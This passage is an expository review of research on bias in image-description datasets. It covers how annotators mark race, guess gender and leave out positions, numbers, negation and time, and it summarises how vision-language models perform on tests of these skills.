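Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a program could tell the groups apart from the descriptions. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random description from one group above a random description from the other. Guessing gives 50%. A program given only which of 100 common words appeared in a description, with racial words removed, scored 61.8%. A program given a numerical summary of the whole sentence's meaning scored 68.9%, but they left the racial words in for that test.

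Zhao and colleagues also scored how positive the wording was on a scale from −1 to 1. Descriptions of lighter-skinned people averaged 0.073 and descriptions of darker-skinned people 0.059. The difference is statistically significant but very small, and they warn that such scoring tools can be biased.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that annotators choose different words for similar images, but the words give reason to doubt this. The five that most strongly indicated darker-skinned people were "cat", "clock", "tennis", "umbrella" and "pizza". "Train" and "cake" most strongly indicated lighter-skinned people. Most of these words name visible things, so the paired photographs probably still differed in content. Covering the people also hid their clothes, posture and much of what they were doing, so the pairing could not take these into account. The 0.03% and 0.54% figures are therefore stronger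 evidence of marking than the word test is of subtler differences.

### Portraits that differ only in the person

Otterbacher and colleagues avoided the problem of matching scenes by using 597 uniform portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which was made for psychological research. The people in it had reported their own gender and race (Asian, Black, Latino or white). Unlike van Miltenburg and Zhao and colleagues, the researchers did not have to judge race from photographs.

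Three annotators in India and three in the United States tagged each portrait, and each annotator could tag up to 20 portraits. The researchers grouped the tags by theme and checked whether each set of ten tags contained at least one about race, a theme that also included nationality, ethnicity and religion.

| Person in the portrait | Annotators in India | Annotators in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 62% | 62% |
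| Asian men | 51% | 58% |
| Black men | 44% | 42% |
| Black women | 35% | 40% |
| Latina women | 29% | 39% |
| Latino men | 31% | 31% |
| White men | 29% | 39% |
| White women | 30% | 28% |

Annotators tagged race significantly more often for Asian men and women than for any other group. They also tagged it more often for Black men than for white people and Latino men, but mainly because of the annotators in India. American annotators tagged race only three percentage points more often for Black men than for white men. Otterbacher and colleagues write that annotators marked the race of Black people in general, but they found no significant difference between Black women and white people.

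These results weaken the explanation that annotators simply mention whichever race is rare in the images they see. White people made up 31% of the portraits and Black people 33%, yet annotators mentioned White people's race less often. If annotators treat White as the default, they seem to have held that assumption before they saw the portraits.

Annotators in India mentioned race for only about 30% of white faces. The rate should have been high if people mentioned the race of whoever differed from those around them. This suggests that white can be the default even in a country where few people are white. The low rates for Latino people are harder to interpret, because annotators may not have recognised them as Latino and so had no obvious word to use.

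Annotators also mentioned Asian women's gender and age less often than those of most other groups, and more often described the shape of their features, with tags such as "round face" and "thin eyebrows". Some of this may be a trade-off, since each tag about a feature leaves one fewer of the ten places for gender or age. Black men received fewer judgements, such as "beautiful" or "normal", than Black, Latina and white women. Tags about personality and emotion did not differ significantly between groups.

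#### What annotators mention first

The order of the tags gives a clue to what annotators noticed or thought most important. Otterbacher and colleagues found that American annotators mentioned race first for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, compared with 5% of white men and 2% of white women. By the sixth tag, they had mentioned race for more than half of the Asian people, but even after all ten tags they had mentioned it for less than half of every other group.

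Judgements and other abstract tags, by contrast, mostly came later. Annotators for datasets such as Flickr30K and COCO wrote one sentence and stopped. A task that ends this early will leave out many of the late judgements but keep much of the difference in how often annotators mention race.

#### Do annotators describe their own group differently?

The linguistic expectancy bias predicts that people use more abstract words to describe those who seem familiar, including members of their own group. Otterbacher and colleagues tested this with the two largest groups of American annotators, white women and white men, by counting how often each group used at least one abstract tag.

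The prediction that annotators would use abstract tags more often for their own group mostly failed. White women used them for 61% of white women, which was not clearly more than for other groups. White men used them for only 48% of white men, their lowest rate for any group, but for 82% of white women and 80% of Latina women. Otterbacher and colleagues suggest that gender mattered more than belonging to the same group, and that white men drew more conclusions about certain women.

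The evidence for that suggestion is thin. White men described only 286 portraits, or about 36 for each of the eight groups, and one man could have described up to 20 of them. The researchers compared white men's and white women's tags for every group and reported one significant difference, for portraits of white women. Its test statistic was 1.94, just below the 1.96 required for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Eight independent comparisons at that level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

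#### What controlled photographs add

In Flickr30K or COCO, an annotator might mention race because of something else in the picture, such as a cultural festival. The portraits rule this out, so any consistent difference between groups must come from the people's faces and hair and how annotators reacted to them. The groups might still differ in other ways, though, such as how attractive annotators found them.

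The portraits can't show how often annotators mention race in ordinary descriptions, and the counts from the datasets are better evidence of that. Someone who has to find ten things to say about a person in a grey T-shirt will soon mention race, even for a white person. The American annotators did so for 39% of white men, while COCO's annotators used a racial word for 0.03% of people who appear white. The portraits are still better evidence that the person's appearance affects what annotators mention.

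### Should descriptions mention race at all?

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators never to mention race as one option for dealing with uneven marking. But some readers want to know the race of the people pictured. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, and depend on written descriptions for what a sighted person would see.

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so could speak both as readers of descriptions and as people whom others might describe wrongly. Overall, they wanted more detail about people's appearance than descriptions usually included. Nineteen said these details were particularly important when identity was the topic of conversation. Others wanted them to know who appears in films and advertisements, to find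 people like themselves, or to judge whether a hair product was meant for hair like theirs.

Some participants also raised the problem that people assume everyone is white, cisgender and non-disabled unless someone says otherwise. Six sometimes described their own appearance, either in posts or before speaking to an audience, partly to counter this assumption. One Indian participant said that other blind people regularly took her for white. If readers make this assumption, removing race from every description would treat the people in the pictures equally but would not change what readers assume.

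But participants did not want every description to mention race. Several worried that this would draw more attention to race than a sighted person would give it, or encourage prejudice among blind readers. They also included less in their own descriptions than they wanted as readers. Only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities when describing photographs of themselves for people they knew, and even they didn't always do so.

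Blind and low-vision people want different descriptions of the same image depending on where it appears, according to a Microsoft article about research by Abigale Stangl. In a news story they might want to know about the setting, while on a dating site they might want details such as race, perceived gender and attractiveness. One participant thought it would be useful to know the race and gender of board members on an employer's website. The annotators of Flickr30K and COCO had no such context.

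#### Appearance or identity

The people Bennett and colleagues interviewed largely agreed that a description of a stranger should use the person's own words if the writer can ask them or check a reliable source. Otherwise, 24 of the 25 preferred visible details, such as skin tone and hairstyle, to labels for race or gender. The same goes for disability: a writer can mention a white cane without deciding how its owner identifies. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a person who identifies as Black, disabled and non-binary. A writer who didn't know that could write "a person with darker skin".

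Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that other people's wrong descriptions of them had harmed them significantly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. This suggests being more careful when guessing gender than when describing skin tone, although the numbers are small. Bennett and colleagues also recruited through activist groups, so their participants were probably more used to discussing identity than most screen reader users.

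Participants were more divided about software that would describe people's race, gender or disabilities. Six wanted companies to release it and improve it later, nine thought companies should deal with its biases first, and ten doubted that it was appropriate. Almost all wanted people to be able to choose whether software analysed their photographs and how it described them. Most automatic descriptions did not mention race, gender or disability at the time of the interviews, so participants were mostly judging software they had not used.

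*You Got Your DEI in my Accessibility*, a 2022 Code4Lib talk for library technologists, asked whether screen reader users should have to make the same mistakes about people that sighted viewers make. Two of Bennett and colleagues' participants had earlier come close to saying yes. They argued that when sighted writers leave out assumptions they have made about someone's identity, they withhold information from blind readers.

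According to Wang and colleagues, naming the race of someone in a picture can deny that person the chance to identify themselves, while leaving it out can contribute to erasing a group. No simple rule therefore satisfies everyone. Describing skin tone instead is a compromise, but it has problems too. To avoid marking only dark skin, writers would have to describe light skin as well, and some participants feared that words like "light" and "dark" would feed prejudice based on shades of skin. One also asked what "medium skin tone" could mean to a reader who has no perception of colour.

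## How often do annotators guess a person's gender?

Annotators often mention gender, though they seldom mention race. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted more than 200,000 words for people in COCO's training descriptions and found that over half were gendered. They also noticed that annotators state a gender when the picture can't confirm it, for example by writing "man" for a snowboarder whose gender isn't visible.

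*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) looked for more of these guesses in COCO's 118,288 training images. In one image, a small figure with a hidden face is snowboarding down a slope. One annotator wrote "snowboarder", but two called the person a woman and two wrote "man" or "guy", so two of the five were wrong whether the snowboarder was a man or a woman.

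In another image, a blurry figure is doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person". Nobody wrote "woman", although nothing in the picture rules it out. For a picture of someone sitting by the sea under a red umbrella, three wrote "woman" and two wrote "person". Bhargava suggests that annotators guess gender from what they expect of motorcyclists or people with umbrellas. These guesses are harder to find than the contradictory ones because the descriptions look consistent.

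Annotators sometimes contradict each other even when the person's gender is fairly clear. Two of them wrote "man" for a person in a wetsuit walking a dog, though Bhargava considered the person obviously a woman.

### Counting the contradictions

To count the contradictions, Bhargava selected images whose five descriptions each referred to a single person with exactly one word from a list of male, female and neutral words.

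| Words for the person in the five descriptions | Images, mainly female words | Images, mainly male words |
|---|---|---|
| Five of one gender | 3,012 | 5,058 |
| Four of one gender, one neutral | 1,345 | 3,199 |
| Four of one gender, one of the other | 77 | 47 |
| Three of one gender, one of the other, one neutral | 60 | 77 |
| Three of one gender, two of the other | 11 | 10 |
| Two of one gender, one of the other, two neutral | 72 | 97 |

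Another 164 images have equal numbers of male and female words, which brings the contradictions to 615. That is a small number compared with the 12,614 images in the first two rows, but the count leaves out every guess that no other annotator contradicted, like the one about the motorcyclist.

Bhargava assumed that when four annotators in five agree on a gender, they are probably right. On that assumption, one annotator mistook a woman for a man in 77 images, and one mistook a man for a woman in only 47. If both mistakes were equally likely, the second number should be larger, because COCO has many more images of men. Relative to the unanimous images, the contradiction rate was 2.5% for women and 0.9% for men. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bhargava attributes it to annotators seeing so many men in these images that they come to expect them.

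The other rows support this in rates but not in counts. Contradictory images with mainly male words outnumber those with mainly female words, 231 to 220. But among images with one neutral word and four gendered ones, the gendered words contradict each other in 4.3% of images with mainly female words and 2.4% of those with mainly male words.

The four-in-five assumption, like any majority vote, can fail when annotators share an expectation. Four of them might guess that an unclear figure in a kitchen is a woman, and the fifth, who guessed "man", might be right. If all five called a woman on a motorcycle a man, the image would count as a unanimous image of a man. Bhargava also selected the images by the words used to describe them, so some may show two people, with different annotators describing different ones. Someone would have to look at the 124 images to tell these cases apart.

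Bhargava's impression from browsing was that annotators assume a person of unclear gender is male much more often than female. This is hard to quantify because someone must first find the images in which the gender is unclear.

### People who are too small to identify

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used REVISE, a software tool that searches image datasets for possible biases, to automatically find images of people whose gender can't be identified. The tool treats a person's gender as unidentifiable if the person covers fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software finds no face. These people were labeled male 77% of the time in COCO and 69% of the time in a random sample of 100,000 images from Open Images, a Google dataset of about 9 million photographs.

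The ratio of male to female labels varied with the scene. Wang and colleagues single out outdoor sports fields and parks, where male labels were 2.9 times as common as female ones, but their figures for transport are higher, at 4.2 times for indoor scenes and 4.5 times for outdoor ones. Shopping and dining scenes were the most even, at 1.2 times.

When a figure is only a few hundred pixels, a gender label is probably a guess from the surroundings. But the 69% share of male labels doesn't measure how many of the guesses are wrong, because most of the people in these photographs may really be men. If exactly 69% of them are, annotators who identified everyone correctly would produce 69% male labels. Annotators who guessed "male" at random 69% of the time would produce the same share, but about 43% of their labels would be wrong.

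Male labels are also common for people in general. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) reports 143,320 male and 76,283 female labels among the original labels for another sample of 100,000 Open Images photographs, so 65% were male. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts the male share at 69.2% for COCO images with a gender label. Unidentifiable people therefore receive male labels only about four percentage points more often than usual in Open Images and eight points more often in COCO. The excess could come from annotators assuming that people are male, or from men appearing more often in the kinds of scene where people look small. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that annotators default to "male" is plausible, but these numbers are not enough to establish it.

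The rule also includes some people whose gender presentation is visible. For example, someone in a dress with their back to the camera has no detectable face, but an annotator who writes "woman" is relying on the dress, not just the surroundings.

In Open Images, a program proposed labels for each image, and annotators then confirmed or rejected them. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), Google relied on either the majority vote of seven crowdworkers or its own trained annotators. Only one trained annotator checked each easy label. Google's easy labels included all those for which annotators later drew boxes, such as "man" and "woman".

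Schumann and colleagues explain that annotators then drew boxes around the people in the training images, but only for the most specific labels. If "man" and "person" were both confirmed, the annotators had to box the men. An annotator who saw a tiny figure in such an image could call it a man or leave it out. When Google later had annotators relabel people and allowed "unknown" as an answer, they chose it for about 40% of the people.

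### Comparing descriptions with direct labels

COCO's only label for people is "person", so researchers who study gender in the dataset usually infer it from the descriptions. In the common method, which Burns and colleagues also used, an image counts as showing a man if at least one description contains "man" and none contains "woman", and the reverse for women. A single annotator's guess can therefore decide the label.

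Zhao and colleagues compared gender labels taken from image descriptions with labels they had collected by asking annotators directly about each person. The direct labels agreed for 66.3% of the 5,413 images with a description-based gender label and gave the opposite gender for 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% could not be reliably given one gender.

The 32.3% overstates how often annotators guessed, because it includes pictures that clearly show both men and women as well as pictures of people who are too small to judge. An annotator who mentioned only the man in a picture of both was not guessing. When both methods gave a single gender, they agreed about 98% of the time, so annotators seem to state a gender without good evidence more often than they get a visible one wrong.

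The descriptions also miss many people. Direct labelling gave one gender to 10,780 images, but the descriptions gave the right gender for only 3,591 of them. Zhao and colleagues improved the results by adding words such as "boy" and "lady" and requiring more of the five descriptions to mention a gender, but every version remained inaccurate or incomplete.

Direct labels are also imperfect. Annotators answered "unsure" for 26.6% of people, and contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who did not fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

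In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) avoided mixed groups by using only images of one person. They worked out each person's gender from a longer list of words, then had three people check 200 images labelled as women and 200 labelled as men. The checkers could reject an image if they could not tell the gender. Their majority verdict matched the label for 92% of the images labelled as women and 95% of those labelled as men.

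In most of the mismatches, the evidence of gender was vague or hidden. One image shows a masked figure in a snowy landscape. Two annotators called the figure a man, while the others wrote "explorer or adventurer", "snowboarder" and "person". The checkers decided that the figure's gender could not be seen. Tang and colleagues conclude that annotators tend to rely on context or stereotypes in such cases.

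The closest estimate of how often annotators guess comes from COCO images that show one person and whose descriptions agree on a gender. That gender is wrong or unsupported about 5% to 8% of the time. The difference between women and men is 16 images against 10, which could easily be chance. The true rate may be higher, because the checkers could have made the same assumptions as the annotators. For example, a checker who expects motorcyclists to be men might confirm that a blurry motorcyclist is a man.

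Researchers still use both kinds of label. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) takes gender from two descriptions of each image in a newer dataset, and keeps only images of one person for which the two agree. This removes contradictory labels, but not cases where both annotators made the same guess. *BioPro* (2025) uses the direct labels for COCO, in which 3,410 images are marked "unsure". These images are useful for testing whether captioning software states a gender when people could not determine one.

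### Who gets a neutral word?

Annotators can avoid guessing gender by writing "person". Bhargava tested whether they do this equally often for men and women. For the test, Bhargava used the first two rows of the table above, where four of the five descriptions give the same gender and the fifth either agrees or is neutral.

Annotators used a neutral word for 39% of these images of men (3,199 of 8,257) and 31% of those of women (1,345 of 4,357). If they treated both alike, the figure would be about 36% for each. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from that expectation, gives 76.36. The threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is 3.84, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

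The difference is smaller when counted by description rather than by image. Each of these images has at most one neutral description out of five, so neutral words make up about 8% of the descriptions for men and 6% for women. For groups, described with words such as "men" and "people", the gap by image was similar, at 49% against 42%, but Bhargava had only 1,049 images and the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

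Bhargava interprets this as annotators being more explicit about gender when they see a woman, which would be a form of marking, with men closer to the default person. But the four-in-five assumption is a problem here too. Suppose annotators tend to write "man" when they can't see a person's gender, and a few cautious ones write "person". Those images would count as images of men and add neutral words to the male total, even if annotators treated clearly visible men and women alike. The test therefore can't distinguish a preference for mentioning women's gender from a habit of guessing "man".

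### How annotators name people playing sports

*Run Like a Girl!* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023), a study of sports, avoids some of this difficulty because it looks at which of two words people choose when the image justifies both. It uses ManyNames, a dataset of 25,000 images in which about 36 annotators per image each named a highlighted person or object. For one woman on a surfboard, 16 annotators wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer". For a man on a surfboard, 6 wrote "man" and 24 wrote "surfer".

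Harrison and colleagues selected images that annotators had given at least one name for a sporting role, such as "skier" or "tennis player", and at least one gender name ("man", "woman", "boy" or "girl"). They discarded images on which annotators disagreed about gender, which left 1,219 images of men and boys and 527 of women and girls. For each image, they calculated sports names as a share of all sports and gender names. This share averaged 46% for men and boys and 35% for women and girls.

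With this many images, the 11-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but individual images vary widely. For one picture of a girl on a skateboard, 13 answers were "skateboarder" or "skater" and 11 were "girl".

Harrison and colleagues argue that people don't think of female athletes as athletes. The names are weaker evidence for this than for a difference in wording, because an annotator may see that a woman is surfing but find her gender more noteworthy, just as people say "female surgeon". Either way, software that learns from the names will associate sports words more strongly with men.

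Part of the gap may come from which sports the men and women were playing. The list of names included "batter", "catcher", "pitcher" and "umpire", and it is easier for annotators to use a sports name when the sport has well-known names for its roles. If more of the men were playing baseball, they would receive more sports names even from annotators who treated both genders alike. The analysis compared men with women across all sports together, so this remains possible. Comparing men with women within a single sport, such as surfing or tennis, would be a better test.

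The task also forced annotators to choose a single name. In a full sentence they can write "a woman surfing" and mention both her gender and her sport, so the gap may be smaller in COCO or Flickr30K. Harrison and colleagues expect the same bias in image descriptions but did not test for it.

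## What do annotators leave out?

Annotators leave out most of what an image shows. A street photograph can contain dozens of objects, each with a colour, a material and a position, and a ten-word sentence can mention only a few of these details. But annotators' choices follow patterns, so researchers can measure and partly predict what they omit.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. They were concerned with software that learns general facts from text and rates a statement as more reliable the more often it appears. One such program, Knext, learned nearly a million times that people can have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 times that they can have spleens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs nearly four times as often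 as "breathed". Plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for the gap. First, people try to be informative, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They leave out what the listener already knows or can work out, so nobody mentions "the man with two legs". Second, people talk about what interests them. A report on a forest fire will mention the dead and injured however predictable they were, but a scratch on someone's left arm is usually too trivial to mention, even though it may be rarer than a pregnancy.

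### Why annotators mention one thing and not another

In the examples from Misra and colleagues, annotators leave out details for two different reasons. They don't mention a bicycle in the background because it is unimportant, and they don't say that bananas are yellow because readers will assume it.

Researchers studied the first cause, importance, before COCO existed. In *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, Spain and Perona (2008) defined an object's importance as the probability that a viewer mentions it first. They could estimate this roughly from simple measurements of the object's region in the image, without knowing what the object was. In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg, Berg and colleagues (2012) built models that use an object's size, position and type, and how unusual it is for its scene, to predict what people will describe.

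The best evidence on typicality comes from experiments on how people refer to objects. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, showed Dutch students six objects and asked them to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. No other object in the set was of the same kind, so naming the object, as in "the tomato", was always enough. The students still named the colour of 75.3% of the objects with an atypical colour, such as a yellow tomato, compared with 14.3% of those with a typical one.

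An earlier experiment in the same paper used colours that ranged from typical to very strange. The less typical the colour, the more often speakers named it, with a correlation of −0.86. Westerbeek and colleagues also used software to check that the strange colours were not simply more visually striking, so the speakers must have been comparing the objects with what they knew about tomatoes or peppers.

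People also mention a property when they need it to tell two things apart, as with "the white woman and Black woman" in COCO. Even then, typicality affects which property they mention. Westerbeek and colleagues describe an earlier study in which speakers could identify an object by its shape or its material and more often chose whichever was unusual, such as the hexagonal shape of a mug or the wood of a key.

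Unlike the annotators of Flickr30K and COCO, these speakers were talking to a listener who had a task to do. The experiments are good evidence that people notice what is atypical and tend to mention it, but the percentages don't apply to descriptions of whole scenes.

### Counting the objects that descriptions miss

Researchers can count omissions directly in COCO because its photographs have both descriptions and separate labels for 80 categories of object. Annotators applied these labels whether or not the object mattered to the scene. Misra and colleagues treated the labels as the record of what was present and compared the descriptions with them.

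They started from the 1,000 most common words in the descriptions and matched them to the categories by hand, so that both "bike" and "bicycle" counted as a mention of a bicycle. They found matching words for 73 of the 80 categories. For each category, they took the training images whose labels included the object and calculated the share in which no description mentioned it:

P(not mentioned | present) = images with the object but no mention / all images with the object

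Annotators left out the most omitted category about half the time. They left out the other categories less often, so at least one annotator in five mentioned most kinds of object more often than not.

A single description leaves out much more than all five together, because an object counted as mentioned if any one of the five annotators mentioned it. Suppose an object is mentioned at least once for exactly half of the images that contain it. It then appears in 50% of individual descriptions if all five annotators mention it in those images, and in 10% if only one does. If every annotator independently has the same probability *p* of mentioning it in every image, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.5, and *p* is about 13%. The true figure is probably higher, since an object that matters to one annotator is likely to matter to the others too.

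Misra and colleagues also recorded the size of the objects missing from the descriptions. In many of the 20 most omitted categories, most of the missing objects were small or medium-sized. This fits the idea that size affects what people mention, but a full test would compare the omission rates of small and large objects within a category, such as forks. If most of the forks in COCO are small, most of the omitted forks will be small even if annotators ignore size.

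The word matching introduces some error too. An annotator who writes "fruit" for a bowl of oranges has arguably mentioned them, but the oranges would count as missing unless "fruit" was among the matching words. The method also works only for things that COCO labels separately, so it can't show how often annotators leave out a colour, an action or the position of one object relative to another.

### Positions, numbers, absences and time

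Besides the maxim of quantity, Grice proposed that speakers say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation) and express themselves clearly (manner). From these maxims and related work in linguistics, Kamath and colleagues predicted that people who describe images will usually leave out four kinds of information.

The first thing annotators leave out is position. Most people would write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog". The longer version gives information that nobody asked for and suggests that the cat matters more. "Left" could also mean either the viewer's left or the dog's. When people do give a position, they tend to describe where the smaller, more movable thing is relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

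Annotators also leave out exact numbers, since "a group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats" and few readers need the exact figure. They rarely have a reason to mention what is absent, such as parrots in a picture of a cat and a dog. They also leave out what happens before or after the moment shown, either because it is obvious (a thrown ball will fall) or because they don't know.

What annotators leave out depends on what the reader wants to know. If annotators knew the cat in an image had just been adopted, they would have a reason to focus on it and perhaps to mention where it was sitting.

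Van Miltenburg had used the lack of such context to explain why annotators add guesses. Both explanations can be right if annotators without a purpose describe whatever seems worth telling. They might add that a boss is scolding an employee, for example, but omit the number of chairs in the room. But a theory that can explain both additions and omissions is useful only if it predicts which to expect. Kamath and colleagues made such predictions for their four kinds of information, then checked them against four collections of text.

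The four datasets were COCO, LAION-2B, and the training data of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. LAION-2B contains about two billion images from the web with the text that websites attach to them. GPT-4, a language model, wrote much of the text in LLaVA-1.5's data. Molmo's data includes older academic datasets and descriptions that annotators spoke aloud.

Kamath and colleagues searched each collection for a few keywords, such as "left of" for position and "before" for time. They then read 100 of the matches for each kind of information and discarded false ones such as "jeans under $25". Multiplying the share of texts that matched by the share of genuine matches gave these estimates:

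| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

In LLaVA-1.5, 12.4% of the texts contained a number word, but a hand check found that only about half of these were genuine matches. Many of the false matches were errors by GPT-4, which had written wrong counts or confused left and right.

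The estimates depend heavily on the choice of keywords. For position, Kamath and colleagues searched only for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". They left out "on" because they mostly found it in phrases such as "on sale". But "a man on a surfboard" also gives a position, so the 3.7% for COCO is the rate for those four phrases, not for all spatial language. For negation, they searched for "not" and "n't" and found matches in 0.2% of COCO's descriptions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had found 0.54% with a longer list that included "no" and "without".

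These rates also don't measure omission the way Misra and colleagues did, because nobody counted the images in which annotators could have mentioned the information. Only about a tenth of COCO's descriptions contain a number from two to ten, but many photographs show just one of each thing, as Kamath and colleagues noticed in a sample of COCO images. It is hard to imagine what the total number of relevant images would be for negation.

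Rare information can still be plentiful in a large collection, since 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million texts. Kamath and colleagues respond that common words are far more frequent ("black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's texts) and easier to learn. Black looks roughly the same on shoes and on a horse, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. They did not study typical colours because models can learn what yellow looks like from other objects and recognise a yellow banana even if few people write about one.

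### Do models lack what the descriptions lack?

Kamath and colleagues tested models on all four kinds of information with questions that people answered perfectly:

- **Position:** 412 photographs of two household objects, where the model had to choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- **Number:** 507 images with two to ten of something to count.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures of single objects, each with four captions of the form "a photo of an object that is not red", only one of them true.
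- **Time:** 200 images, where the model had to decide whether each showed the moment before or after an event.

The test used two types of models. The CLIP models, trained on LAION, score how well a text matches an image. The others answer questions in words.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Five CLIP models | 26.0–30.6% | 43.4–64.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 52.0–59.0% |
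| LLaVA-1.5 (larger version) | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo (better version) | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 87.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |

The CLIP models did worse than guessing on negation because they ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions deny something true of the object. Given a picture of a red cup, a model that ignores "not" scores "a cup that is not red" as a good match and chooses one of the three wrong answers. The same models did best on counting, but Kamath and colleagues had adapted that test from LAION captions, so the images may have been in the models' training data.

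The last four models in the table are closed, meaning their developers don't publish the training data. They did far better than the CLIP models and LLaVA-1.5 on everything except negation. So models can learn most of these skills, but we can't tell from these results whether the developers used better descriptions or some other method.

#### Does more data help?

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion LAION images. Errors on a standard object-recognition test fell steeply as models and datasets grew, but errors on position and time did not. Errors on negation fell only slightly and remained at about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

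This is good evidence that more text of the same kind would not have fixed CLIP. The paper's title, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, is a broader claim, but model size made a considerable difference in at least one case. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on position, and the smaller one scored 37.6%.

Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model whose training data included captions translated from other languages. It did slightly better than the ordinary version on negation but worse on the other three tests. They concluded that speakers of all languages leave out the same information, but one model's scores can't establish this. On counting, the model scored 23.3% and the ordinary version 43.4%, but the ordinary version may have trained on more of the test's original captions, which would have given it an advantage.

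#### Is the missing information the cause?

If missing descriptions caused the failures, models whose training data includes those descriptions more often should do better. This holds for some comparisons but not all. Descriptions of position and time are less frequent in Molmo's data than in LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo scored higher on both. Its higher score on position may be partly because it also learned from the coordinates of objects, which a word search can't find.

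An experiment on counting provides more direct evidence. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. Its score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7% when only 6.9% did. The result points in the expected direction, but the difference between the two versions is about 19 of the 507 images.

*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that models struggle with negation partly because of a shortage of data and partly because of the way they compare images with texts. Kamath and colleagues make a similar point about CLIP. In training, CLIP has to pick the right text for an image from a batch. The text "a dog on a beach, not wearing a collar" will usually be the only one in the batch about a dog on a beach, so the model can pick it correctly while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

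#### Newer models

All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, on the half of the position test in which the correct answer is "on" or "under", and reports that it got nearly everything correct. That half is easier, since Kamath and colleagues found that models had more trouble with "left" and "right".

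*HANCLIP* (2026) reports that many modern CLIP-type models still perform near chance on NegBench, a test of captions that contain negations.

*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models on counting, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its questions differ from those of Kamath and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable. Many models got more than 85% of the simple questions right, and the largest Qwen3.5 model reached 92.9%. But with a canvas full of scattered symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best exact score at 49.0%, and most open models stayed below 10%.

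Two other tests by Deng and colleagues are more relevant to omission. When asked to count something that was not in the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for detailed description makes models too ready to find things. They also showed models pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a lobster with one claw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 73.6%, and many older models scored between 20% and 40%, often because they gave the usual number instead of the number shown.

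Letting the Qwen3.5 models reason before answering raised their scores by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. This required no new descriptions, so at least some counting errors come from how a model works out its answer rather than from what annotators left out.

### Is leaving something out an error?

A description that mentioned everything would be useless to most readers. COCO annotators were also told not to describe unimportant details, so someone who left out a bicycle in the background was doing the job correctly. Annotators can supply more, since they mention numbers and absences much more often when asked to.

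Leaving an object out of a description creates label noise when someone turns the description into labels and marks unmentioned objects as absent. If an annotator describes a street with a parked bicycle as "A man is walking his dog," the description is true, but a "no bicycle" label based on it is false. Software trained on such labels will learn to predict whether people mention a bicycle rather than whether one is there. Misra and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that learns to predict separately whether an object is visible and whether a person would mention it.

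Which answer is more useful depends on the task. A robot that avoids obstacles must detect the bicycle whether or not it is worth mentioning. Software that writes short captions should usually leave it out. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar point about text when they note that a program that analyses grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow.

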